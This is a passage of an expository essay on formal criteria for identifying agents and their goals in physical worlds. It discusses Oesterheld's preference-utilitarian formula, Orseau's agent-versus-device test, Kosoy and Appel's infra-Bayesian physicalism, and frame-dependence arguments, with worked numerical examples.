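Here $s@i$ is the fact that structure $s$ exists at step $i$. Without the time step, identical structures at different times would have identical goals, and none could want something for itself without wanting it for all the others in the same place.

The prior $P(u)$ is the plausibility of a goal before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests favouring simple goals, for example by giving a goal of complexity $K$ the weight $2^{-K}$, regardless of whether the goal is evil or banal.

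The likelihood $P(s@i \mid u)$ is harder to interpret, because the physical world contains only the structure, with no "true intentions" behind it. Oesterheld treats "the structure's goal is $u$" as equivalent to "something that wanted to maximize $u$ chose this structure". The likelihood is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser with the goal $u$ would have put $s$ into that space at that step. For any one goal, these probabilities add to 1 over all the structures that could fill the space. If thousands of structures would serve the goal equally well, each gets only a small share of the probability, which is why no structure has a high likelihood given the goal of increasing entropy.

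Equating goals with purposes makes the inference possible, but the difference between them matters for welfare. Someone who wanted dead mice might well choose a mousetrap, so the formula gives the mousetrap that goal. The formula may also underrate the goals of agents who can't act on them. Suppose a prisoner's cell will never open. If the imagined chooser knows this, a chooser who wants the prisoner to escape has little reason to pick a brain full of escape plans over any other, so such a brain is hardly evidence of that goal. If the chooser doesn't know, the same brain is strong evidence. Oesterheld concedes that the likelihood still needs a more formal specification. That specification would have to include what the chooser knows.

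### A worked example

Two cells that can each be ON or OFF have four possible structures. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about them. One is a goal $u$, with a prior of 0.1. The other is indifference, a constant utility function that gives every history the same value, with a prior of 0.9. An indifferent chooser picks each of the four structures with probability 1/4. A chooser who wants $u$ picks "both ON" with probability 0.7. If both cells are in fact ON, the posterior probability of the goal is

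$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.07}{0.295} \approx 0.24.$$

Now suppose "both OFF" would serve the goal just as well, so the chooser picks each with probability 0.35. The posterior for "both ON" falls to $0.035/0.26 \approx 0.13$. The structure promotes the goal as well as before, but it is less distinctive.

To get the welfare of a structure, Oesterheld takes the value that each goal gives to the actual history and weights it by the posterior:

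$$U_{s@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid s@i)\,u(h).$$

If $u$ gives the actual history a value of 1 and indifference gives it 0, the structure's welfare is 0.24 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. If the history frustrates the goal, so that $u(h) = 0$, the structure's welfare is 0 in both cases. Oesterheld calls this quantity expected utility, but there is no actual utility hidden behind the structure for it to estimate.

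The value of a whole history is the total over all time steps and all finite sets of cells:

$$\sum_i \sum_{s@i} U_{s@i} = \sum_i \sum_{s@i} \sum_u P(u \mid s@i)\,u(h).$$

This is Oesterheld's version of preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to satisfy the preferences of all individuals as far as possible. Economists usually write total utility as a sum over a given list of agents, $\sum_n U_n$, but this version doesn't need the list to be supplied.

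### Why rocks are meant to drop out

In the version that Oesterheld adopts, the posterior probabilities of all goals add up to 1 for every structure, so the total is the same for a rock as for a brain. The rock should still have almost no effect on which histories count as better, because nearly all its probability is meant to go to constant utility functions, which give every history the same value. Oesterheld also considered asking about each goal separately whether a structure has it, which would allow a structure to have several goals or none.

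In the two-cell example, suppose that the chooser who picks "both ON" with probability 0.7 picks each of the other three structures with probability 0.1. For each of those three, the posterior probability of the goal is $0.01/0.235 \approx 0.04$, which is below the prior of 0.1. A goal that makes some structures more likely must make others less likely, and an indifferent chooser explains those others better.

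The size of a structure also limits how much weight a goal can get. An indifferent chooser picks each setting of $n$ ON/OFF cells with probability $2^{-n}$, and no chooser can pick a setting with probability above 1. The evidence can therefore raise the odds of a goal over indifference by a factor of at most $2^n$. For two cells the factor is 4, so the posterior reaches only 0.31 even if the goal makes the chooser certain to pick "both ON". For the 22 cells of a glider, the limit is about 4 million, which still leaves a goal with a prior of one in a trillion very improbable. Complicated goals can get substantial weight only in structures with many cells, which is a desirable result.

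But this doesn't exclude rocks completely. In the unsuitable structures, the goal still had a posterior of 0.04. The goal keeps its full prior in a structure that the chooser would pick exactly as often as an indifferent chooser would. Even a grid of 100 cells has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ sets of cells at every step, and nearly all are meaningless scatters. If each of these keeps a tiny weight on the same few simple goals, together they could outweigh everything on the grid that looks like an agent. A goal and its exact opposite need programs of nearly the same length, so the two might cancel out, but a difference of a few bits, which depends on the programming language, is enough to prevent this.

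Oesterheld, too, warns that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" might dominate the comparison between histories. This is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula. Oesterheld responds that critics should look for such flaws, and that the formula may need to be revised or discarded as a result.

Oesterheld cites Tomasik's (2006) *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* as an introduction to the ethical questions. In that essay, Tomasik accepts that a thermostat's preference might matter to an extremely tiny degree, but thinks it would probably be better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. Tomasik also considers whether microscopic processes that behave like thermostats might dominate because there are so many of them, and replies that a digital thermostat is far more complex than a bond between two atoms, and that complexity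 plausibly adds moral weight.

Oesterheld's formula contains no such weight. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, no structure can have a welfare above 1, and a mouse can't count as much as ten million thermostats unless the formula assigns nearly all of each thermostat's probability to indifference. That is unlikely, because very few arrangements of matter would keep a room at a steady temperature, which makes a working thermostat strong evidence for that goal. Someone who shares Tomasik's view of the mouse would have to add a weight or a threshold. Tomasik considers using either degree of agency or degree of consciousness to decide which organisms' preferences count, and finds it plausible that either is enough.

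### Infinite sums and unsettled choices

No program can evaluate the formula even for a simulated world, because it sums over all structures and all possible goals and uses incomputable simplicity weights. Applying it to the real world would also require full information about every particle and a translation of the scheme into the actual laws of physics. Oesterheld therefore offers it as a first step towards stating what "better" means, and doesn't expect anyone to apply it as it stands.

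The sums may also fail to have a value. A world with infinitely many cells or time steps can have infinite welfare, and comparing totals would rank it equal to any other such world. Even when a sum is finite, its value can depend on the order of the terms. For example, $1 - \frac12 + \frac13 - \frac14 + \dots$ adds up to about 0.69, but the same numbers add up to about 0.35 if we repeatedly take one positive term and then two negative ones. Oesterheld responds to the first problem by comparing the two series themselves instead of their totals. If one history adds 2 units of welfare at every step and another adds 1, the difference is positive at every step, so the first is better. This works when the differences add up to something positive. When the running total of the differences doesn't settle, Oesterheld would call the histories incomparable or about equally good, and the order of the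 terms can still matter.

Another difficulty is that the likelihood refers to a rational chooser, and philosophers disagree about what rationality requires. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a thousand dollars next to it. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the box. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the box, because people who do so usually find the million. Whether a brain disposed to take only the box is well suited to getting rich therefore depends on which theory is right, and so does its posterior for the goal of getting rich. Oesterheld thinks specifying the likelihood may require solving this problem first.

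The method also needs a scale for utility. The functions $u$ and $2u$ rank all histories the same way and lead to the same choices, so nothing about a structure can show which one it has. But $2u$ counts twice as much in the total. The simplicity prior doesn't help much, since multiplying a utility function by $2^{1000}$ takes only a slightly longer program, and that version would outweigh the others. Restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this. Oesterheld mentions that option but otherwise sets the problem aside, hoping that it is fair enough to determine everyone's utility function by the same method.

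Tomasik gives a reason to doubt that. If an agent's only possible outcomes are eating 62 cookies and eating 63, then on a scale that runs from each agent's worst outcome to its best, the 63rd cookie counts for as much as the difference between torture and a fulfilling life does for someone else. Tomasik would weight preferences by their intensity instead, but Oesterheld's formula has no measure of intensity apart from the scale it can't determine.

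### When belief replaces fulfilment

The formula counts what happens in the history, whether or not the structure could know about it. A person who dies wrongly believing that their life's work survived fares badly on this account. Hedonists think that only experience matters, and Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), adapts the formula for one kind of hedonism, on which happiness consists in believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. For an agent $a$ at step $i$, the change replaces the value of the actual history with the value one would expect from the agent's physical state:

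$$H_{a@i} = \sum_u P(u \mid a@i)\,\mathbb{E}[u(h) \mid a].$$

The expectation is an average over all the histories that might contain this agent. Suppose the structure with a posterior of 0.24 usually occurs in histories that fulfil its goal, so the expected value is 0.8, but the actual history frustrates it. Its welfare under the first formula is 0, and its hedonic welfare is $0.24 \times 0.8 \approx 0.19$.

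Oesterheld reasons that brains usually come to believe something by learning that it is true. His example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read about it, looked at statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her memories encode all of this. If one can infer from those memories that the environment is in a bad state, the formula counts Anna as unhappy.

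But a body contains much more information than its owner can use. Traces of pollution in Anna's bones might reveal the state of the environment even if she had never read about it. People also misuse the information they have. In Oesterheld's second example, Bob knows accident statistics that imply he has a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash in the next year. Like many drivers, he thinks he drives better than average, and puts the chance at 0.0001%. If he prefers not to die this way, he is happier than the formula implies.

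To deal with this, Oesterheld suggests ignoring most of an organism's physical detail and considering only the algorithm it carries out, while conceding that it is hard to say which algorithm a physical system carries out. Another objection is that good news makes people happy only for a while, so perhaps only recent changes in belief should count. But comparing an agent's current beliefs with its beliefs a moment ago requires knowing which earlier structure was the same agent. The original formula avoided that question by treating each time step separately. Oesterheld's alternative is to give more weight to beliefs the agent is currently thinking about. This would avoid the need for identity over time, but it would require a way to tell which beliefs those are.

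### Goals against mechanisms

In Oesterheld's formula, the only alternative to having a goal is being indifferent. Orseau and colleagues compare goals with a stronger rival, a mechanical rule. Their system receives an input and produces an output at each step. A *device* description gives the rule from inputs to outputs directly. An *agent* description gives a goal, and derives the outputs by assuming that the system mostly does what is best for that goal. Let $M_d$ be the probability that all the device descriptions together, each weighted by its prior, give to the observed outputs, and let $M_g$ be the corresponding probability for all the agent descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

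$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The test case is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and on what is directly ahead, which gives 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ possible rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes a best move, with an unknown error rate. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so lower is better, and a difference of one point is a factor of about 2.7.

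| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then switches to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
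| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Although the detour to the blue balloon is inefficient, it is nearly 100,000 times as probable under the agent description as under the mechanical one, because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The triangle that appears to switch goals counts as an agent only if the agent descriptions allow switching. Without switching, its agent score is 92.1, and a mechanical rule describes it better.

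The method gives the random triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device, but neither description fits. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score about 138.6, which is better than both. The method compares only these two kinds of description, so a high probability of being an agent means that goals fit better than these particular rules.

Orseau and colleagues find it harder to make the comparison fully general. With a simplicity prior over all programs, the devices include a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device using a fixed number of extra bits, so a device description can never be much worse. They suggest a prior that also penalizes long computations, but it doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling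 the penalty on complicated goals, from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$ for a goal that takes $\ell$ bits to describe. This correction is ad hoc, and the answer then depends partly on how one balances the two sides.

Both methods reject a falling stone as an agent, but for different reasons. For Orseau and colleagues, Newton's laws describe the stone better than a goal does. For Oesterheld, almost anything in the stone's place would also have fallen, so the fall is no special evidence that the stone has the goal of reaching the ground. The methods disagree about a thermostat, which is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues because its rule is as simple as its goal. Oesterheld's formula gives that goal a lot of weight because few structures would serve it. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, like Oesterheld's, compares goals with chance rather than with mechanical rules, so it also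 rates the thermostat highly.

If a world contains many thermostats and few animals, this disagreement could determine which of its histories is best. The comparison with mechanisms seems more faithful to Dennett, who considers the intentional stance useful when it predicts more easily than physics does. However, Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. Using their method on a crowded grid would require testing every set of cells, as Oesterheld does, and deciding which cells supply each set's inputs.

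ELSI's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World* describes a research project that studies the choice of interpretation itself. The project uses an *interpretation map*, a function from a system's physical states to an agent's beliefs and goals. Some systems have one or more consistent interpretations of this kind, and others have none. For example, a counter that records heads and tails has several. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, we can interpret it as expecting heads with probability 4/6 if its belief started with every bias of the coin equally likely, or 5/8 if it started out more confident that the coin was fair. Both interpretations stay consistent with Bayes' theorem however the coin lands. Requiring consistency therefore excludes some interpretations but doesn't always leave exactly one.

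### Asking which programs the world runs

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of agents, starts from programs instead of regions. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), a theory of the world doesn't mention any boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy explained the motivation in a podcast interview, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). An agent that stands outside the world has to describe everything in terms of its own observations. The laws of physics may be simple, but they describe fields and particles, and the rules that translate these into what a camera shows are extremely complicated.

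Such an agent can also take absurd theories seriously. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel goes black. In a description of the world in pixels, "physics changes whenever every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than "physics stays the same", but the same law would be very contrived if stated in terms of particles. Kosoy's agent therefore describes the world from no particular viewpoint and then looks for itself in it: "I'm searching for where inside this universe this source code is running." The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

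This requires a way to tell which programs a physical world is running. Kosoy and Appel start with a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the world, and apply an operation they call the *bridge transform*. Roughly, a program is running if the state of the world depends on its output.

Suppose a program can output 0 or 1 and we don't know which. If the output is 0, a lamp is on with probability 0.9. If it is 1, the lamp is on with probability 0.2. The two distributions differ by 0.7 and share the remaining 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such a case the probability that the program is not running is at most the shared part, here 0.3. If the lamp had the same chance of being on either way, the limit would be 1, and the lamp would be no evidence that the program was running.

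This resembles an intervention, but a program's output is a mathematical fact, so nobody can intervene on it. The test works only for someone who is uncertain of the output. Kosoy notes that if we ask whether the universe is running "2+2", the answer is always yes. Ordinary probabilities aren't enough, because with them more or less every program counts as running. The theory therefore uses *Knightian uncertainty*, in which one considers a set of probability distributions without saying how likely each is, and judges a choice by the distribution under which it does worst.

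Asking about programs makes many of the earlier boundary problems irrelevant. A program can run on a chip or in a huge arrangement of gliders, and move between them, without anyone having to say which cells belong to it. Values can also be about which programs run. Kosoy and Appel describe an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. This agent cares whether the universe runs the computation of a Life history with gliders in it, whatever the computer is made of. A piece of that history counts only if it includes everything in the past that influenced it, so a glider must come with its surroundings and origins.

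However, the bridge transform doesn't produce a definite list of individuals. It can show that some programs are running, but it never rules out that others are too. Kosoy and Appel argue that this is unavoidable, because a closer look at the world might reveal small-scale features that depend on further programs. The transform also doesn't record how many times a program runs, so it can't distinguish one agent from two exact copies.

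If an agent judges by the worst case and can't rule out that a bad program is already running, it acts as though the program is running. Preventing the program then achieves nothing, so running more programs can never make things worse by the agent's values. Kosoy calls this condition the *monotonicity principle*. For example, if a selfish agent can have only two experiences, of a red room and of a green room, having both must be at least as good as having only one, and having neither must be the worst possible outcome.

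It follows that no world can be worse than nothing and that death is always the worst outcome for a selfish agent. Most people can imagine a life worse than death, so this is a serious problem for using the theory to assess welfare. Kosoy and Appel call it "an odd state of affairs" and consider several responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the formalism is flawed, and that we should accept the conclusion. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) takes a more attractive route. It calls the requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier theory and removes it with new definitions.

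A complete list of running programs would include some that aren't agents, such as one that adds two numbers, so one would still have to pick out the agents. Kosoy and Appel measure how well a program pursues a given goal by comparing its policy with policies drawn at random. If only one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well, the program scores 10 bits. When the goal is unknown, a high score by itself means little, because a program that always gives the same output perfectly achieves the goal of always giving that output. One therefore has to weigh the score against the complexity of the goal, much as Oesterheld does for structures. Large programs also usually contain smaller ones, some of which may pursue goals of their own.

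## Whether agents exist only relative to a chosen description

Every test so far requires the person applying it to choose something, such as a distribution over starting states, a set of variables, a limit on how long a recovery may take or a prior over goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no theory can avoid such choices. In their view, any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices that someone has to make to determine whether the system is an agent.

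They work from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency, but treat adaptation as a condition of its own, which makes four. A frame therefore contains four choices:

- a boundary between the inside of the system and the outside;
- a set of causal variables for judging whether the system is the source of what it does;
- a principle for telling meaningful goal pursuit from trivial goal pursuit;
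- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

An agent has to meet all four conditions, so even if a system meets three of them in every frame, whether it is an agent can still depend on the choice that determines whether it meets the fourth.

### Where the agent stops

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. When the person taps along a dark corridor, they feel the floor at the tip, so for this activity the stick is part of the observer. If they instead run a hand along the stick to find out how thick it is, they treat it as part of the world. Moving the boundary in this way changes the person's inputs from forces at the tip to pressure on the palm. Abel and colleagues conclude that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries.

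Individuating agents means deciding which systems to count, so it doesn't help to reply that the person and the person with the stick are simply two systems, each of which either is an agent or isn't. Abel and colleagues accept that choosing a boundary may just be choosing which system to talk about, but say that their argument doesn't depend on this condition alone.

Their other evidence is harder to dismiss, because we can move the boundary without changing the machine. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A program that learns a video game usually shrinks the screen image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. The program does the same thing either way, and Jiang calls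 the boundary "only a subjective choice". Yet the standard measures of how well the program is doing depend on where we draw the boundary.

In Jiang's simplest case there are two equally likely screens and only one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 on one screen and 0 on the other. The program can't distinguish the screens and always predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is always wrong if the boundary leaves both screens as possible inputs, but exactly right if the boundary merges them into one input. The program earns an average reward of 0.5 under either boundary. A standard theorem guarantees it an average of at least 0.5 when the screens are merged, but only at least −0.5 when they are separate, which is uninformative because rewards are never negative.

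The best policy can also change with the boundary. Here is a numerical version of Jiang's abstract construction. A player goes left or right and then comes to a door. The door is red with probability 0.9 after going left and 0.6 after going right; otherwise it is green. Button A opens red doors, button B opens green ones, and there is a prize behind every door. The camera registers colours, but the shrinking step turns the image grey.

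If the boundary encloses the shrinking step, the player's inputs are coloured images. The best policy is to press the matching button, which always wins, whichever way the player goes first. If the boundary leaves the shrinking step outside, the inputs are grey images. The best policy is then to go left and press A, which wins 90% of the time, and going right, which was optimal under the first boundary, is a mistake. Jiang points out that a program that sees only grey images may learn nothing useful by copying an expert who sees colours, because the expert has no reason to go left.

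However, the average reward of any fixed policy is the same wherever we draw the boundary. A player that goes left and presses A wins 90% of the time on any of them. The boundary changes only which policies we compare it with, because some boundaries include policies that use colour and others leave them out. So Jiang's result is about whether the player could have done better, not about what the player does or what happens as a result. This still affects several of the earlier tests, because Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally to changes, and Oesterheld's formula depends on what a rational chooser would have picked.

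In a computer game, chance events come from a random-number generator. If the boundary is drawn so that the inputs include the generator's state, nothing in the game is random. The best possible player then knows every roll of the dice in advance, and all human gamblers play badly by comparison. Jiang notes that every reinforcement learning problem has an equivalent version in which the inputs determine every outcome.

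Jiang still finds conclusions that don't depend on the boundary, by reanalysing a standard learning algorithm using only quantities that are the same for every boundary. These quantities are averages of the program's own candidate predictions over the situations it could reach. By this measure, the constant prediction of 0.5 is valid whether or not the screens count as different inputs. A theory of individuals could also look for verdicts that stay the same when the description changes.

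### Variables, goals and adaptation

Abel and colleagues treat the other three choices more briefly. They judge whether a system is the source of its actions using the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that the test's results are relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the number of agents depends on how the system is modelled. Some learning systems consist of a *critic*, which predicts the reward for each action, and an *actor*, which uses those predictions to choose actions. If the model has separate variables for the prediction and the action, the test finds two agents. The critic's goal is to match its predictions to the reward, and the actor's goal is to get a high rating from the critic. A coarser model of the same system contains only one agent. But some models are still wrong, and Kenton and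 colleagues reject a diagram in which the critic is an agent and the actor isn't, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

Identifying agents by their goals is difficult because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted that temperature, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is. Indifference between all outcomes fits every behaviour. We need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, such as a preference for simple goals.

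The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. For example, a chess program that plays different moves in different positions, but always the same move in the same position, adapts to its opponent if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change. Abel and colleagues cite a proof, from earlier work by some of them, that every policy is adaptive by some standards and not by others.

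These arguments show that deciding whether something is an agent requires a standard, but not that all standards are equally good. Orseau and colleagues can reject the rock's supposed goal because it predicts the rock's behaviour no better than physics does. Abel and colleagues describe the choices in a frame as arbitrary, but they also suggest choosing frames for their power to predict or explain. If some frames predict better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical for now, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of the main claim to later work.

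### Relative to a frame, but still objective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Agency then could not be an objective feature of anything.

Whether something is an agent can depend on the chosen description and still be an objective matter. A train passenger's speed is 0 relative to the seat and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both figures are objective. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends its definition of agents in a similar way. The definition depends on what counts as outside, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead one looks for effects, how long an object must stay stable and what maintains it. Relative to these choices, an agent must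 be able to keep itself within a set of safe states, keep its large-scale features stable and make a difference outside. The paper holds that this is "not an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying a level of description, and that one should compare systems only under matching choices. For example, a chess player who is thinking has no effect on the board over the next second but has a large effect over the next hour. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different time spans.

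Speed is also relative to a frame, but anyone who knows how two frames move relative to each other can convert measurements from one to the other, and some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues offer no way to convert judgments about agency between frames and identify nothing that is the same in all of them. This leaves a separate judgment for each frame, which may be acceptable for a scientist who studies learning programs, but someone who wants to add up welfare can't use a total that is one life in one frame and two in another.

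Kagan and colleagues want to replace frames with three classes of information processing. Class I systems react to their inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states but transform inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't sufficient.

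A device's class can also depend on how we describe it. Suppose a device multiplies each input by a number $w$ and then adds the input to $w$. If $w$ starts at 1 and the inputs are 1, 1 and 1, the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. If we call $w$ a parameter of the rule, the rule changes with use, and the device is in Class III. If we call $w$ part of the internal state, only the state changes and the rule stays the same, so the device is in Class II. Similarly, Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. The second entry may refer to the whole loop of thermostat, heater and room, in which case the class depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

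### Letting prediction or physics choose

Even if frames are unavoidable, one could still look for the best one. Abel and colleagues suggest turning Dennett's intentional stance into a rule that selects the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. This would exclude a frame in which a rock is an agent that wants to convince people it is a rock. People could still disagree, because the most useful frame depends on what they want to predict and how much they can calculate. A coach can usefully treat a football team as one agent with a plan, while a doctor at the same match needs to consider each of the eleven players separately. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle would predict equally well without treating anything as an agent.

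Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes a physical criterion instead. It builds on Landauer's principle, by which erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Fagan defines the intelligence of a system as

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}.$$

$W_{\text{causal}}$ is the useful work that the system causes in its environment, compared with what would have happened if its boundary had been passive, so the work done by an avalanche is not attributed to a bystander. $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the information that the system processes irreversibly, in *nats* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Fagan also defines a second efficiency, the goal-directed work per nat of information that the system preserves, and calls it "consciousness" in a strictly operational sense.

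A joint search then finds the boundary and the internal encoding, which groups microscopic states into meaningful ones. The parts inside the boundary must form one connected system, and the environment may affect them only through the boundary. The boundary and encoding must keep the distinctions the system needs for prediction and control, and avoid processing anything superfluous. Among the candidates that meet these conditions, the agent is the one that maximizes both efficiencies.

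This is a definite proposal, but it may draw the boundary in strange places. Suppose a crane does a million joules of useful work. The electronics in its control stick process 10 nats irreversibly, while the operator's brain processes $10^{12}$. A boundary around the control stick gives an intelligence of 100,000 joules per nat, but one that also encloses the operator gives about a millionth of a joule per nat. The requirement to keep whatever is needed for control might rule out a boundary around the stick alone, but what is needed depends on the goal, and Fagan's goals are "externally specified". One boundary also may not maximize both efficiencies. Fagan's criterion therefore replaces the choice of boundary with a choice of goal and scale, and Fagan describes identifying the system as a modelling decision.

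### One history in two sets of variables

A very small world shows how much depends on the choice of variables. It has two cells, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. At every step, its law keeps $a$ the same and resets $b$ to 0. We can also describe this world by $a$ and $c$, where $c$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 when they agree. This loses no information, because $b$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $c$ differ. The four possible states change as follows.

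| $a, b$ now | $a, b$ next | $a, c$ now | $a, c$ next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the last column, $c$ always equals $a$. So in one description $b$ resets regardless of $a$, while in the other $c$ copies $a$ at every step.

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ start as independent fair coins. After one step $b$ is certainly 0, so if $a$ is 1, Biehl's integration score for the pair $a$, $b$ is $\log_2\big(0.5/(0.5 \times 1)\big) = 0$ bits. For the pair $a$, $c$, both of which are then 1, the score is $\log_2\big(0.5/(0.5 \times 0.5)\big) = 1$ bit. By Biehl's test, $a$ and $c$ form an entity and $a$ and $b$ don't. The measures of Krakauer and colleagues change too. After the first step, $b$ contains no information, while $c$'s present state gives one bit of information about its next state.

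Interventions, which might be expected to reveal the real causal structure behind the statistics, also give results that depend on the description. Changing $a$ never affects $b$, but it changes $c$ one step later. Doubrovinski's tests need regions with many bits, so imagine a thousand such pairs side by side. If we fill the $a$ cells with random bits, the $b$ cells are unaffected, so the $a$ cells are separated from the $b$ cells. But the $c$ cells contain an exact copy of those bits one step later, so the $a$ cells transmit to the $c$ cells.

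The results differ because "change $a$ and leave everything else alone" means something different in each description. Suppose all the values are 0. Changing $a$ while holding $b$ fixed gives $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Changing $a$ while holding $c$ fixed gives $a = 1$, $c = 0$, and then $b$ must be 1, so the second intervention changes both of the original cells.

If we start from $a$ and $c$, then $b$ is the cell whose definition mentions two others, since it is 1 when $a$ and $c$ differ. So we can't dismiss $c$ as artificial just because its definition mentions two cells. A better argument against $c$ uses distance. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are a thousand cells apart and influence travels one cell per step. If we place $c$ where $b$ is, it copies $a$ immediately across a thousand cells, which the law doesn't allow any ordinary cell to do. Requiring effects to be local therefore rules out $c$ in this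 case, but it doesn't favour either description if $a$ and $b$ are neighbours.

### Which changes of description matter

It helps to sort changes of description by what they preserve. Few people would worry if a bizarre recoding that nobody would use changed which things qualify as agents under a theory, but it would be much worse if merely renaming the cells did.

| Change | Example | What it preserves |
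|---|---|---|
| Renaming the states of a cell | In a cell that can be empty, red or blue, calling red "blue" and blue "red" | Every cell as a separate part |
| Relabelling the cells | Shuffling the cells and adjusting the law to match | Every cell as a separate part |
| Merging cells into blocks | Writing two neighbouring cells as one cell with four states | Roughly where things are |
| Recoding whole configurations | Giving each state of the entire grid an arbitrary number | Only which whole state follows which |

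Renaming states or relabelling cells doesn't change Biehl's scores, as long as the probabilities carry over to the new description. Each pattern and each of its parts then has exactly one counterpart with the same probability.

Doubrovinski proves a similar theorem for tests based on interventions. It applies when each new cell corresponds to exactly one old cell and the new cell's state is a new name for the old cell's state. The translation must be computable in both directions, and translating a state and then running the law must give the same result as running the law and then translating. The empty state must keep its name. Cell $c$ doesn't qualify, because its state depends on two old cells.

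By the theorem, there is a constant $c_H$, which depends on the translation and the two laws, such that any region that transmits to another at threshold $k$ still does so at $k + c_H$ in the new description. The same holds for separation and for lineages. Each disturbance in one description corresponds to exactly one in the other, so the condition that three quarters of them must get through is unaffected. A program that worked in the old description will work in the new one if we attach a translator to it, which adds at most $c_H$ bits. Distances on the grid don't enter the definitions, because the law alone determines which cells are neighbours. We can therefore scatter a glider's cells across the grid without destroying it as an individual, provided that we change the law so that the same cells remain neighbours.

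Suppose a pattern splits into four individuals at every threshold from 20 to 9,900 bits, and the translator takes 500 bits. In the new description, the split must appear at every threshold from 520 to 9,400. If the original range were only 800 bits wide, the theorem would guarantee nothing. The size limit on descendants carries over only if the smallest possible size doesn't drop when the threshold rises slightly.

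The theorem guarantees even less when the translation is complicated. An arbitrary shuffle of a million two-state cells takes about 18 million bits to write down, while the cells themselves hold only a million bits, so the theorem still applies but guarantees nothing. The actual verdicts may change much less than the theorem allows, because the new law contains a lot of information about the shuffle, and Doubrovinski's conditions take the law as given.

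Whether the verdicts survive merging is an open question. Suppose that each new cell records the states of two neighbouring old cells, with cells 1 and 2 forming the first new cell, cells 2 and 3 the second, and so on. If the first new cell is "OFF, ON", the second must begin with ON. We can then no longer change one new cell without changing its neighbours, so the definition of an intervention fails. The sizes of regions are also overstated, because ten old cells hold 10 bits, but the nine new cells, with four states each, count as 18 bits. Doubrovinski suggests measuring a region's size by the information it carries, and says that nobody has checked whether the main result about descendants under the parity rule would survive this. The change from $b$ to $c$ raises the same difficulty, because it keeps a block of two cells intact but divides it differently.

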